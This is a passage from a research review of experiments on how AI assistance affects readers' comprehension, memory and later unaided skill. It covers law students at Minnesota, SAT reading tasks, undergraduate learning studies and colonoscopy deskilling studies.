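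Half had 10 minutes, which pilot tests had shown to be too short, and half had 30. Within each half, people could use a chatbot that had access to all the documents during the first third of the time, throughout, during the last third, or never. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgements about their reliability, and lost points for mistakes. Afterwards, without the chatbot, people wrote down the main idea of every document they could remember:

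| When people had the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled of 7, 10 minutes | Documents recalled of 7, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

With only 10 minutes, people wrote better essays if they had the chatbot from the start than if they got it near the end, when many had no time to use it well. With 30 minutes, people who began on their own wrote higher-scoring essays than those who had the chatbot from the start. The overall pattern is statistically significant, but no two of the 30-minute groups differed significantly in their essay scores, and in the 10-minute groups neither kind of early access was significantly better than having no chatbot.

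The evidence on memory is a little firmer. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout recalled about one document fewer than those who never had it, a statistically significant difference. For those who had it only at the start, the shortfall was of borderline significance. They worked without AI for the last 20 minutes, as long as the group that got the chatbot late had worked alone at the start, but they seem to have made less use of the time. Compared with the 10-minute groups, people who had 30 minutes and started alone came up with about two more arguments that the chatbot hadn't given them, while those who started with the chatbot came up with almost no more.

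People who had the chatbot throughout were also worse at judging which documents to trust, getting 34.0% of these judgements right compared with 44.3% for people without it. This may matter more for close reading than their poorer memory of the documents, because asking who produced a document, and why, most clearly distinguished Wineburg's historians from the students. A test of true and false statements about the documents showed no effect of timing, but it may have been too crude to detect one. Average scores were only 50% to 59%, and guessing would give about 50%.

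Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot late made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. Eight people in the late group had written only arguments against the company's offer before the chatbot became available, then added some in favour that the chatbot had also mentioned. They had already read the documents and taken a position, so they could use the AI to look for what they had missed.

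This supports reading first and asking AI later when there is time. However, early AI use helped in an experiment with law students at the University of Minnesota, which the next section describes.

### Tools that ask something of the reader

The success of Etkin and colleagues' Socratic chatbot suggests that having the AI ask the questions can also preserve understanding. The theory from the first section predicts a benefit, since a reader who has to answer must produce an explanation before receiving one. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of being questioned. People had to take part in the Socratic discussion but could ignore the tutor, so some of the benefit may have come from spending longer on the passage. Those who spent more time with the Socratic chatbot did gain slightly more. Nobody received the same questions on paper, so the experiment does not show whether the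 AI was needed.

Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software*, made the most direct test of whether readers benefit from doing more of the work. In their main experiment, 32 people read six documents of about 500 words and added three notes to each by selecting a piece of text. The kind of note changed from document to document:

- The AI wrote a summary of the selected text.
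- The AI wrote a summary with blanks for the reader to fill in.
- The reader wrote a prompt and the AI answered it.
- The AI asked a practice question and the reader answered it.
- The reader wrote a note and the AI suggested improvements.
- The reader wrote a note without AI.

Two hours later, they took a six-question test on each document from memory. The median score was 4 for the documents with AI summaries and 5 for each of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They found writing their own notes much more demanding than filling in blanks but did no better on the test. They ranked writing without AI last of the six methods and filling in blanks first.

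This result seems to conflict with the English school experiment, in which note-taking clearly beat using a chatbot. Chance may be part of the reason, because a test with 32 people and six questions can detect only fairly large differences. But Joshi and Vogel also found no significant differences in further versions with a 24-hour delay and with harder documents. A more interesting possibility is that readers had to do something in every condition. Even to get AI summaries, they had to go through the document and choose three parts to summarize. In an earlier experiment with 30 people, the researchers compared this with a button that placed all three summaries automatically. One participant remarked that the button would encourage people not to read the document, but test scores did not differ there either.

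Experienced readers usually aim to evaluate a text as well as remember it. *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for junior researchers reading academic papers. Before each section, a reader can request a question about it and type an answer. AI agents representing different disciplines then assess that answer and offer their own, and the reader can revise. The software also identifies key sentences in advance but hides them until the reader highlights part of one. Junior researchers in early trials had asked for help that checks whether they have missed something after they have tried for themselves.

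In a two-week study, 46 junior researchers scored higher on critical thinking when they read with one or more AI agents than with none. Scores did not differ significantly between one agent and several. Readers with several agents compared the agents' perspectives more, but the extra material could overwhelm them. The agents commented on both readers' notes and their answers, so it is unclear which kind of exchange helped. The study does show that AI can support the kind of questioning that was rare in Fu and colleagues' university course.

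### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because some measure the work people produce with an AI's help and others measure what they retain. People generally produce better work while an AI is helping them, but they don't necessarily know more afterwards. The water experiment measured both. Among people given 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote the highest-scoring essays but remembered no more of the documents than anyone else.

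The same distinction affects the wider research on AI in education, which appears much more favourable. *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025, covering far more than reading, that generally link AI use to moderate or large gains in achievement. Kreijkes and colleagues also warn that several studies in this field let students use AI during the assessment itself, so some of the reported gains may reflect the AI's work rather than the students' learning. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study with tests before and after, in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT felt more engaged but did worse than students who studied in the usual way.

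In studies that tested people afterwards, the clearest losses in understanding or memory occurred when readers saw only an AI summary instead of the source. When readers also had the full text, the losses were smaller or absent, and some tools helped.

How much thinking the reader still has to do probably matters too, but the evidence is mixed. Taking notes, answering a chatbot's questions and working alone first were each associated with better memory or understanding in at least one experiment. Joshi and Vogel's results are the main evidence against a simple rule that more effort means more learning, but they are compatible with the Bjorks' narrower claim that only some difficulties are useful. A reader who has already selected and thought about a passage may gain little from typing a note about it.

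The effects also depend on how well people would have done without help. The Socratic chatbot helped weaker readers most, and early access to a chatbot looked most useful when people had too little time to read seven documents. Even an incomplete explanation can help someone who would otherwise not have understood or finished the text.

Newer models may change some of these results. Kreijkes and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already dated in 2024, and a current model would probably write a summary that kept more of the material covered by the ACT questions. Better accuracy is less likely to improve readers' memory. When Zhi, Kumar and Lee tested their chatbot, they found no case in which it misrepresented a document, but people who relied on it throughout still remembered less.

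The evidence has a larger gap on long texts. The English pupils' passages were under 400 words, which a teenager can read in a few minutes, so the chatbot saved them almost no reading. A lawyer with a forty-page judgment, or a scholar with fifty articles, may have to rely on an AI's account of much of the material or go without one. Missing something also matters more in a long text, because there are more exceptions to lose.

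## An experiment with law students in which early AI use helped

Four law professors at the University of Minnesota, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, tested whether lawyers who use AI to help them learn an area of law reason worse about it afterwards. They published the results in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*. Their participants, about 100 second- and third-year law students, had 12 pages of legal sources to read on servitudes that burden personal property, which is much harder material than a school history passage. A servitude is a restriction or duty that stays with property when it changes hands. Lawyers mostly deal with servitudes on land, so the rules for movable goods were probably new to the students.

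### Four tasks in three hours

Each student played a junior lawyer taking instructions from a partner. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the paper on the experiment, describes the tasks in detail. The partner's first email asked for a memo setting out a legal rule and its exceptions, based only on five sources. The partner wanted to know how the elements of the rule fitted together, so summarising each source in turn was not enough.

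Half the students, chosen at random, used Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, for this first memo. In an interview with the American Arbitration Association, *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explained that the researchers told these students to upload the sources and ask for a synthesis of the rule. The students were then to read the sources themselves, check the AI's answer against them, and ask follow-up questions about anything unclear or thin. The other half read the sources and wrote the memo without AI.

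All the students then went through the same three further tasks:

| Task | Time limit | Who had AI | What students could consult | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo synthesising the five sources | 75 minutes | Half the students | The sources | Much better memos with AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions | 10 minutes | Nobody | Nothing | No difference |
| Write a memo applying the law to a client's situation | 60 minutes | Nobody | Their own first memo | Better memos from the early AI users |
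| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Everybody | Their second memo | Weak memos improved, and many strong ones got worse |

Before running the experiment, the professors preregistered a prediction that early AI use would do harm. They expected the AI group to write better first memos but then struggle to apply the law alone, because research outside law had suggested that people engage less with material when they use AI.

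The first half of the prediction came true. AI improved the first memos by 50% to 70%, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. The average student with AI was at the 71st percentile for quality, compared with the 25th for the average student without it, according to an article on the trial by the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas. The AI group was also faster, averaging about 61 minutes compared with about 69.

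On the application task, however, the early AI users did better than the control group. The professors had designed the trial to detect harm, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result. They also assigned students to the groups at random, so the AI users' advantage probably came from how they had worked on the first task.

The AI group saved only about eight minutes, so most of its members can't simply have pasted in the AI's answer and moved on. They seem to have spent much of the hour reading, checking or rewriting. By contrast, most of the undergraduates in Fu and colleagues' course stopped after the three prompts they needed for credit. The law students also didn't have to rely on the AI to find the law, and finding material is where the news chatbots in Suzgun and colleagues' tests made most of their mistakes.

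### Better understanding or better notes

Schwarcz thinks the result clearly came about because AI helped students understand the rule, and they still understood it when they no longer had the AI. His evidence is that the AI group's advantage on the application task disappeared when the researchers controlled for the quality of the first memo. Students whose first memos were equally good did about equally well on the second, whether or not they had used AI.

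This inference is weaker than it looks, because AI changed the quality of the first memos. Suppose that able students working alone write memos worth 6 out of 10, weaker students write memos worth 4, and AI adds 2 points to both. Controlling for memo quality then means comparing able students without AI to weaker students with it, since both score 6. If the two groups go on to do equally well, the weaker students have caught up. Their memos were equally good, so AI must also have helped the weaker students in some other way, which the statistical adjustment hides.

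Other problems work in the opposite direction. If graders' marks measure a memo's quality only roughly, controlling for the marks removes only part of the influence of quality. And with about fifty students in each group, an advantage can seem to "go away" when it has only become too small to detect. Random assignment supports the finding that early AI use helped, but it doesn't support the explanation in the same way, because nobody assigned students at random to write good or bad memos.

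Even if the first memo accounts for the whole advantage, it could have helped in two ways. Students who wrote a good memo may have understood the law better. But they also had the memo beside them during the application task, and a clear statement of the rule and its exceptions would have made the rule easier to apply. They could no longer use the AI, but the memo may still have contained some of its wording.

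The multiple-choice test is the best evidence on this point, because students took it without their memos. The two groups averaged 3.86 and 3.88 correct answers out of six, so the AI users probably didn't understand the law much better. But a six-question test is crude. With groups of this size, a rough calculation puts the margin of error at about half a question either way, so the test could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Applying a rule to new facts may also require a kind of understanding that multiple-choice questions don't measure.

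*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* offers some support for Schwarcz's explanation. In that experiment, undergraduates had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a closed-book test immediately afterwards, those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than those who weren't. A week later, they were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead. AI can therefore help people learn material they retain, at least when they are studying a topic rather than interpreting particular sources.

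How those undergraduates used the AI seemed to matter. Students who only had it write for them handed in much better essays on the first day, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than the control group's. This finding is based on only a handful of people, 9% of the AI users. The closest match to the Minnesota students is probably the 27% who had the AI both explain things and do some of the writing. Their test scores were 0.58 standard deviations above the control group's on the first day and 0.28 above a week later, though the later difference could be due to chance. The Minnesota students did all their tasks in one session, so their trial can't show how much of the benefit would have lasted a week.

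A follow-up trial could separate the two explanations by letting only some students keep their first memos, or by giving students who had worked alone a good memo written by someone else. The difference may not matter much for desk work, since lawyers normally keep their notes. It matters more for Schwarcz's suggestion that AI could make junior lawyers better in oral argument and client meetings. The closed-book questions were the closest of the four tasks to those situations, and the early AI users had no advantage on them.

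### Why AI revision made strong memos worse

The professors also expected AI to improve everyone's second memo, and to help students who had written weak ones the most. The weak memos did improve, by nearly two points for the lowest scorers, according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas. But many of the strong ones got worse, by as much as eight points. Midwest Frontier AI notes that the students' ranking stayed much the same while their scores moved closer together, which researchers often call a levelling effect.

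The improvement in weak memos is easy to explain, because a competent AI can add a missing counterargument or fix a muddled structure. Schwarcz offered a speculative explanation for the strong memos in the interview. By the last task, the students had been working for well over two hours with money at stake, and they had only 20 minutes to finish. He suspects that they deferred too much to the AI, which made precise wording vaguer and added repetition. Writers easily overlook ambiguity in their own text because they already know what they meant.

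The lease from the first section shows how this could happen. A careful student might write that the tenant "may not give notice while any rent remains unpaid", and an AI asked to polish the sentence might change it to "must pay all outstanding rent before leaving". The new version is smoother, but it moves the deadline for paying from the day of the notice to the day of departure, so a tenant who relied on it could send an invalid notice. To catch the change, the student has to read the AI's version as closely as the original lease, at the end of a long, timed session.

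Some of the levelling may have nothing to do with AI. Part of it could be regression to the mean, as with Etkin and colleagues' weak and strong readers, because a memo's mark depends partly on luck and on the grader. Everyone had AI for the revision, so there was no comparison group of tired students revising for 20 minutes without it. Such a group would also test Schwarcz's explanation, since fatigue may lead writers to make a good memo worse whatever tool they use.

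Earlier research by members of the same group suggests that levelling depends on the model and the task. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found that GPT-4 helped law students with simple multiple-choice exam questions but not with complex essays. A later trial, covered in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), found that newer tools improved both the quality and the speed of legal work. Schwarcz said that even the strongest students benefited in that trial. He therefore doubts that the Minnesota result simply reflects a weak model, and suspects that the problem is using AI to polish carefully considered work when time is short.

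At least one account of the trial, TaxProf Blog's *Is AI the Devil?*, misstates when AI levelled the quality of students' work. It says that bringing AI in early tended to improve poor first drafts and worsen first-rate ones. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Centennial Man's *To AI or not to AI…* (2026), this happened when students used AI to revise their second memos at the end. A lawyer who trusted the blog's version would avoid AI at the stage where it helped.

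### Was there enough time to read?

The most substantial public criticism of the trial appears in the comments on *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?*, a post on the widely read philosophy blog Leiter Reports. One reader argued that 75 minutes was too little time to absorb the sources and write a memo on an unfamiliar subject. If so, the trial compared reading with AI to hurried reading without it, and the result is unsurprising.

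Schwarcz replied that the sources totaled fewer than 5,000 words, that the memo needed only about 750, and that the team had chosen the time limit after testing it. The control group used an average of 69.46 minutes, which he took as a sign that the limit was about right. He said the team also had a reason to set a generous limit, because it hoped to find that students who read for themselves would do better later. When the reader asked how the 69 minutes divided between reading and writing, Schwarcz said the team had no way of knowing.

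The control group's average of more than 69 minutes could also mean that some students were short of time. Nobody could go over 75 minutes, so many must have worked until close to the limit, and some would probably have used more time. Reading 5,000 words takes about 20 minutes at an ordinary speed, but a student comparing five legal sources will reread them several times. Schwarcz accepted that some students would have done better with longer, but said the team had meant time to be a factor because lawyers usually work under time limits too.

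The finding may apply only to readers who are short of time. In the experiment on the contaminated water supply, starting with the chatbot looked better only for people who had too little time. The Minnesota trial had only one time limit, so it can't show whether students with a whole day would also have done better by starting with AI.

Another reader on the blog asked what kind of reasoning the trial had tested, and suggested that synthesising sources and applying a rule to facts are "closure-oriented" tasks, because the framework for the answer is settled in advance. Other legal work is "generative", such as advising a client in an emotionally and strategically complicated dispute, where the lawyer has to decide what the relevant questions are. The reader suspected that AI is good for the first kind of task but reduces the originality that the second kind needs. That would fit what happened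 to the strongest memos, though nobody in the trial did a generative task. In close reading, extracting a rule from five sources is closer to the first kind, while finding an interpretation of a poem, or noticing that a line of cases rests on a doubtful assumption, is closer to the second.

The professors' advice goes somewhat beyond what they tested. In an article quoted in the University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Nicholas Bednar ’16, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen, and Daniel Schwarcz Co-Author* (2026), they recommend using AI mainly for work that a lawyer can independently assess and explain, giving it narrow parts of a project rather than whole assignments, and avoiding it when tired or badly pressed for time. This is sensible, but the trial did not compare narrow assignments with broad ones or rested students with tired ones. The advice about time pressure also seems to conflict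 with the water experiment. Perhaps a rushed reader benefits from an AI's explanation of the sources but lacks the time to check its edits.

### Understanding one rule and learning to read

In the trial, students who used AI did better work on one client's problem, under rules they had just studied with its help. That finding is narrower than Schwarcz's claim, quoted in Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, that using AI well "can also make you a better lawyer". The researchers did not give the students new sources on a different subject, so the trial can't show whether they had become better or worse at reading law. Liu and colleagues, whose experiments the next section describes, did test people on new problems after taking the AI away.

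Schwarcz is more cautious when he talks about teaching. He said in the interview that his students will forget most of the tort and contract law he teaches them, and that he really wants them to be able to learn such law for themselves. A three-hour trial can't show how years of AI use affect that ability, and he still thinks losing it is the biggest risk. The paper warns that lawyers, especially new ones, may lose or never develop the capacity "to sit with a hard question, to trace an argument through its premises".

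For that reason Schwarcz bans AI in his first-year classes and gives closed-book exams. He argues that students need to learn to spot ambiguous language, invent hypothetical cases and anticipate counterarguments before they can question an AI's answer properly. Lundeberg saw much the same habits in legal experts and rarely in novices. The students in the trial had already had at least a year of law school to acquire them, so their results may not apply to beginners. Schwarcz admits he has no data to support the ban.

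A trial with patent lawyers gives his argument some indirect support. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), David Autor and colleagues found that using an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones. Drafting a patent differs from interpreting a judgment, but the result is what one would expect if people need some expertise before they can learn from an AI's work.

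## What happens to ability when the AI is taken away

The law students in the Minnesota trial did better unaided work after using AI, but they were still applying rules they had studied with its help, so the trial doesn't show whether using AI changes how well people handle new material. Researchers have tested people without AI after a few minutes with it, a week after a single session, and after several months of use. One team studied people who lost access to an older kind of software after using it for more than ten years. The longer studies are better suited to detecting a lasting loss of skill, but most have weaker designs and involve work other than reading.

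### After a few minutes

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on reading. They recruited 201 Americans online and gave them comprehension questions from SAT practice materials. Everyone first answered one simple question alone. A randomly chosen group then answered five questions with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, while the others answered the same five with a sidebar of general test-taking tips. Everyone then answered three more questions without a sidebar. The session took about 13 minutes.

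The team analysed results from 85 people who had used the AI version and 83 controls, after excluding anyone who failed an attention check or the first question. On the three unaided questions, the AI group answered 76% correctly and the controls 89%. The AI group skipped 8% of the questions and the controls 1%. The team counted any answer in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the passage in that time.

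Some of the gap therefore comes from giving up rather than misreading. Dividing each group's solve rate by the share of questions it attempted roughly separates the two. The AI group attempted 92% of the questions and got about 83% of those right (0.76 ÷ 0.92). The controls attempted 99% and got about 90% of those right (0.89 ÷ 0.99). Counting only attempted questions shrinks the gap from 13 points to about 7, which suggests that giving up accounts for a little under half of the gap and wrong answers for the rest.

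This calculation is approximate because the published rates are rounded, and giving up explains less of the gap if the people who skipped a question would have got it wrong anyway. The difference in skipping also depends on few cases. With three questions per person, 8% is about 20 skipped questions in the AI group, compared with two or three among the controls.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why people gave up, neither of which the experiment tested. One is that people who get answers in seconds come to expect tasks to take seconds, so unaided work feels harder than before. Each use of AI would then make the next one more tempting. The other is that people learn what they are capable of by struggling with problems, so those who hand the problems to an AI don't find out.

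Lack of practice could also explain the result, including the wrong answers. The controls had just worked through five similar questions by themselves, while people in the AI group could have had the AI answer all five. Those who did would have missed the warm-up, but they may have been no worse at reading than when they arrived. Liu and colleagues partly allow for this, saying that, at a minimum, AI takes the place of practice through which people develop lasting competence.

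People also had little reason to persist. The team paid everyone $3.40 and gave instructions similar to those in its earlier experiments, which told people that wrong answers carried no penalty. A lawyer reading for a client has more reason to persist.

In one of those earlier experiments, on fractions, the team asked people how they had used the AI. Most (61%) had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the unaided problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the controls. The loss was concentrated among people who had mainly asked for answers.

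However, people chose whether to ask for answers or hints, so the groups may have differed in other ways. People who had the AI but reported not using it solved 89% of the unaided problems, compared with 77% for the controls. Neither group relied on AI, so something else, such as motivation, probably explains most of that difference. It could also explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints, even though all the groups had scored similarly on three easy problems beforehand.

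The reading experiment is good evidence that AI can lower people's effort and accuracy on the next few texts. It can't show deskilling because it was one short session with an immediate test, and nobody knows whether people would still have done worse an hour later.

### After a week

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, by the economists Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes, reports a longer-lasting result in the opposite direction. Undergraduates who could use AI to learn about a technical topic and write an essay on it were still ahead a week later. Of the 211 participants, 204 returned for that second session, where they also wrote a new essay without AI. They had not known there would be more tests, and only 5% reported looking up anything about the topic in the meantime.

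In the July 2026 version of the paper, whose figures differ slightly from those in earlier versions, students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the control group on the first day and 5.1 points higher a week later. The control group averaged 56.3% on the first test and 49.5% on the second. These gains are for everyone allowed to use AI, including the third or so who didn't use it.

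Both groups spent about the same total time on the task. The control group spent 53% of its time on writing and related work such as note-taking, and 45% on reading and searching. Students allowed to use AI spent about 5 percentage points less of their time on writing, and used most of that time for reading and searching instead.

The experiment is an unusual test of delegated reading because AI access led students to read more. They had little to gain by skipping the background text, which was under 1,400 words and took five or six minutes to read. The result supports the idea that AI can help people learn when it frees time for reading, but it is weaker evidence about people who use AI to avoid a long text.

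Contractor and Reyes also compared students who used AI in different ways. They had an AI model sort the students' ChatGPT conversations, and it classified 49% of AI users as mainly having the AI explain things and 32% as mainly having it do the work, usually the writing. The table shows each group's advantage over the control group in standard deviations:

| Main use of AI | Test, first day | Test, a week later | Essay, first day with AI | Essay, a week later without AI |
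|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Writing | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

The two groups differ less in their test scores than in their essays. Even the students who had AI do the writing were somewhat ahead of the control group a week later, though none of the one-week figures in the table is statistically significant on its own.

The students had also chosen how to use the AI. Those who had it write for them spent 17% less time reading and searching than those who had it explain things, perhaps because the topic interested them less. The division into these groups is also uncertain, since an earlier version of the analysis put only 9% of AI users in the group that had the AI just write for them.

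Other experiments make the overall benefit less surprising. Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often came from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner. For example, high school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted version of GPT-4 later scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on an exam without it. But in another experiment, an AI tutor based on the course text raised exam results by 0.34 standard deviations.

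In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the quarter of students with the lowest grades gained almost nothing on the first day's test. The benefit went mostly to students with higher grades, so AI may widen some gaps in learning even when it helps the average student.

### When students decide how long to study

Contractor and Reyes caution that they measured learning in a fixed amount of time. Students had little else to do with their time in the lab, but outside it, many use AI to finish sooner.

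In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require students to read and adjust a graph on the screen. The graph problems were much harder to give to the AI systems of the time.

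Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change among fifth-graders. Students taking a related college placement test also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised. This is good evidence that many were using AI, although the researchers had no direct record of it.

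The evidence that they learned less is weaker. The team analysed 6,698 answers to questions that the software assigned at random in supervised placement tests. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25%. That would lower a 60% chance of answering correctly to about 53%. The true fall in the odds could plausibly be between 2% and 44%.

In unsupervised tests, by contrast, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85%, presumably because students used AI during the test. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI can explain both a fall under supervision and a rise without it. But cheating could explain the rise while something else caused the fall.

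One possible explanation is a decline in reading ability. Students have to read a word problem before they can solve it, and reading scores were already falling before chatbots became popular. But in supervised tests, results on word problems and graph problems did not clearly diverge during the two years or so before ChatGPT, so a decline in reading would have had to start affecting the results at about the same time as chatbots arrived.

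The study also can't link individual students' habits to their results, because the study-time records and the placement tests cover different groups. Rismanchian and colleagues nevertheless describe the pattern as a sign of "cognitive surrender", a term Shaw and Nave use for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. Time records alone don't show how carefully students examined an answer. Some may have asked for an explanation, understood it and moved on more quickly.

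### After months of use

The best-known evidence on experienced professionals comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. That study was about colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they look.

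*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the AI was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

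In the three months before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they performed without AI. Differences in patients' age and sex did not explain the drop.

Many other things changed at the same time, though. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones in unrecorded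 ways.

Osmani also doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. He thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues' own explanation is similar. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors may still have had the skill but used it less.

The results from days with AI are also hard to interpret. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was below their rate before they had AI, though the difference could be due to chance. Randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. One possible reason for the lower result is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Another, suggested by Budzyń and colleagues, is that AI helps less than the trials implied. If doctors in the trials had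 also become worse at working without AI, comparing detection with and without it would have made AI look more helpful than it was.

The drop may have mattered less for patients than the headline figures suggest. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, proposed "skill reallocation" as a better description than deskilling. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and can pay more attention to the rest. Doctors might spend less effort watching for growths and more on making sure they have seen the whole bowel wall. Similarly, if AI found the relevant clauses in legal work, lawyers could spend more time interpreting them. Skill reallocation is only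 a possibility, because the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else.

In a published reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to test whether the effect was real.

### What the follow-up found

A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

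The table shows the detection rates in each study. The Polish figures are for examinations with at least one adenoma, while the Norwegian figures are for those with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
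| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the AI. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had it, but once the team adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did no better afterwards than at the start. The AI seems to have helped them while they used it without improving their own skill much.

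Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because they measured unaided performance at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A drop that appears while people are alternating between working with and without AI might fade once they stop using it. This would fit Osmani's suggestion that the Polish doctors had changed their habits.

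But the Norwegian study can't rule out a lasting loss. Among experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have paid little attention to the AI's markings and so had little reason to come to rely on it.

The less experienced doctors' results did not change, but this could conceal some harm. On average, they did their final set of examinations about a year and a half after their first, and they would normally have improved with practice over that time. A comparison group that never used AI would have helped to show whether AI had held them back, but neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study had one.

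A three-year study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues has the same difficulty. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it covered 53 doctors who did some colonoscopies with AI and some without. In examinations without AI, the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve, and the others did not change significantly. This is reassuring because the doctors kept using AI, as those in Poland did, but for much longer. However, the study does not show how much they would have improved if they had never used AI.

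### After more than ten years

People may be more likely to lose a skill if they stop using it completely. The doctors in Poland did almost half their examinations without AI, and when they did use it, they still had to guide the camera and look at the screen.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had continuously used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When it was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team.

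Of these studies, this one comes closest to the ordinary meaning of deskilling, because the accountants had once known how to do the work. But forgetting a routine procedure is different from becoming a worse interpreter, since someone can look up a forgotten procedure, while a reader who no longer thinks to ask who wrote a document may not realise they have skipped that question.

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite research showing that heavy use of automation has weakened airline pilots' manual flying. This finding is a poor guide to what happens to reading, because controlling an aircraft by hand is partly a physical skill.

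### People learning something new

Beginners who use AI may never acquire the skills that experienced professionals risk losing. Shen and Tamkin, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, tested how AI affects people learning something new. They gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task using an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

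The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Scientific American. The gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group's score was about a quarter lower. Some later papers, including *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), mistakenly call this a 17% reduction.

AI users did not finish significantly faster, so they do not seem to have traded learning for speed. They must have spent the time on something that taught them less than working out the code themselves. The result is the reverse of Contractor and Reyes's, even though people in both experiments were learning unfamiliar material. One likely reason is that the quiz tested what the engineers would have learned by writing the code, which the AI could do for them. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, AI could write the essay, but the test covered the topic, which students could learn about by reading.

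The engineers who had used AI did particularly badly on questions that asked them to find errors in code. This part of the experiment is the most relevant to close reading, because code with an error can look reasonable, and finding the error means working out what each line does rather than what it was supposed to do. Checking a summary of a lease against the lease itself is a similar task. However, a contract or a poem may support several reasonable readings, whereas code usually either works or doesn't.

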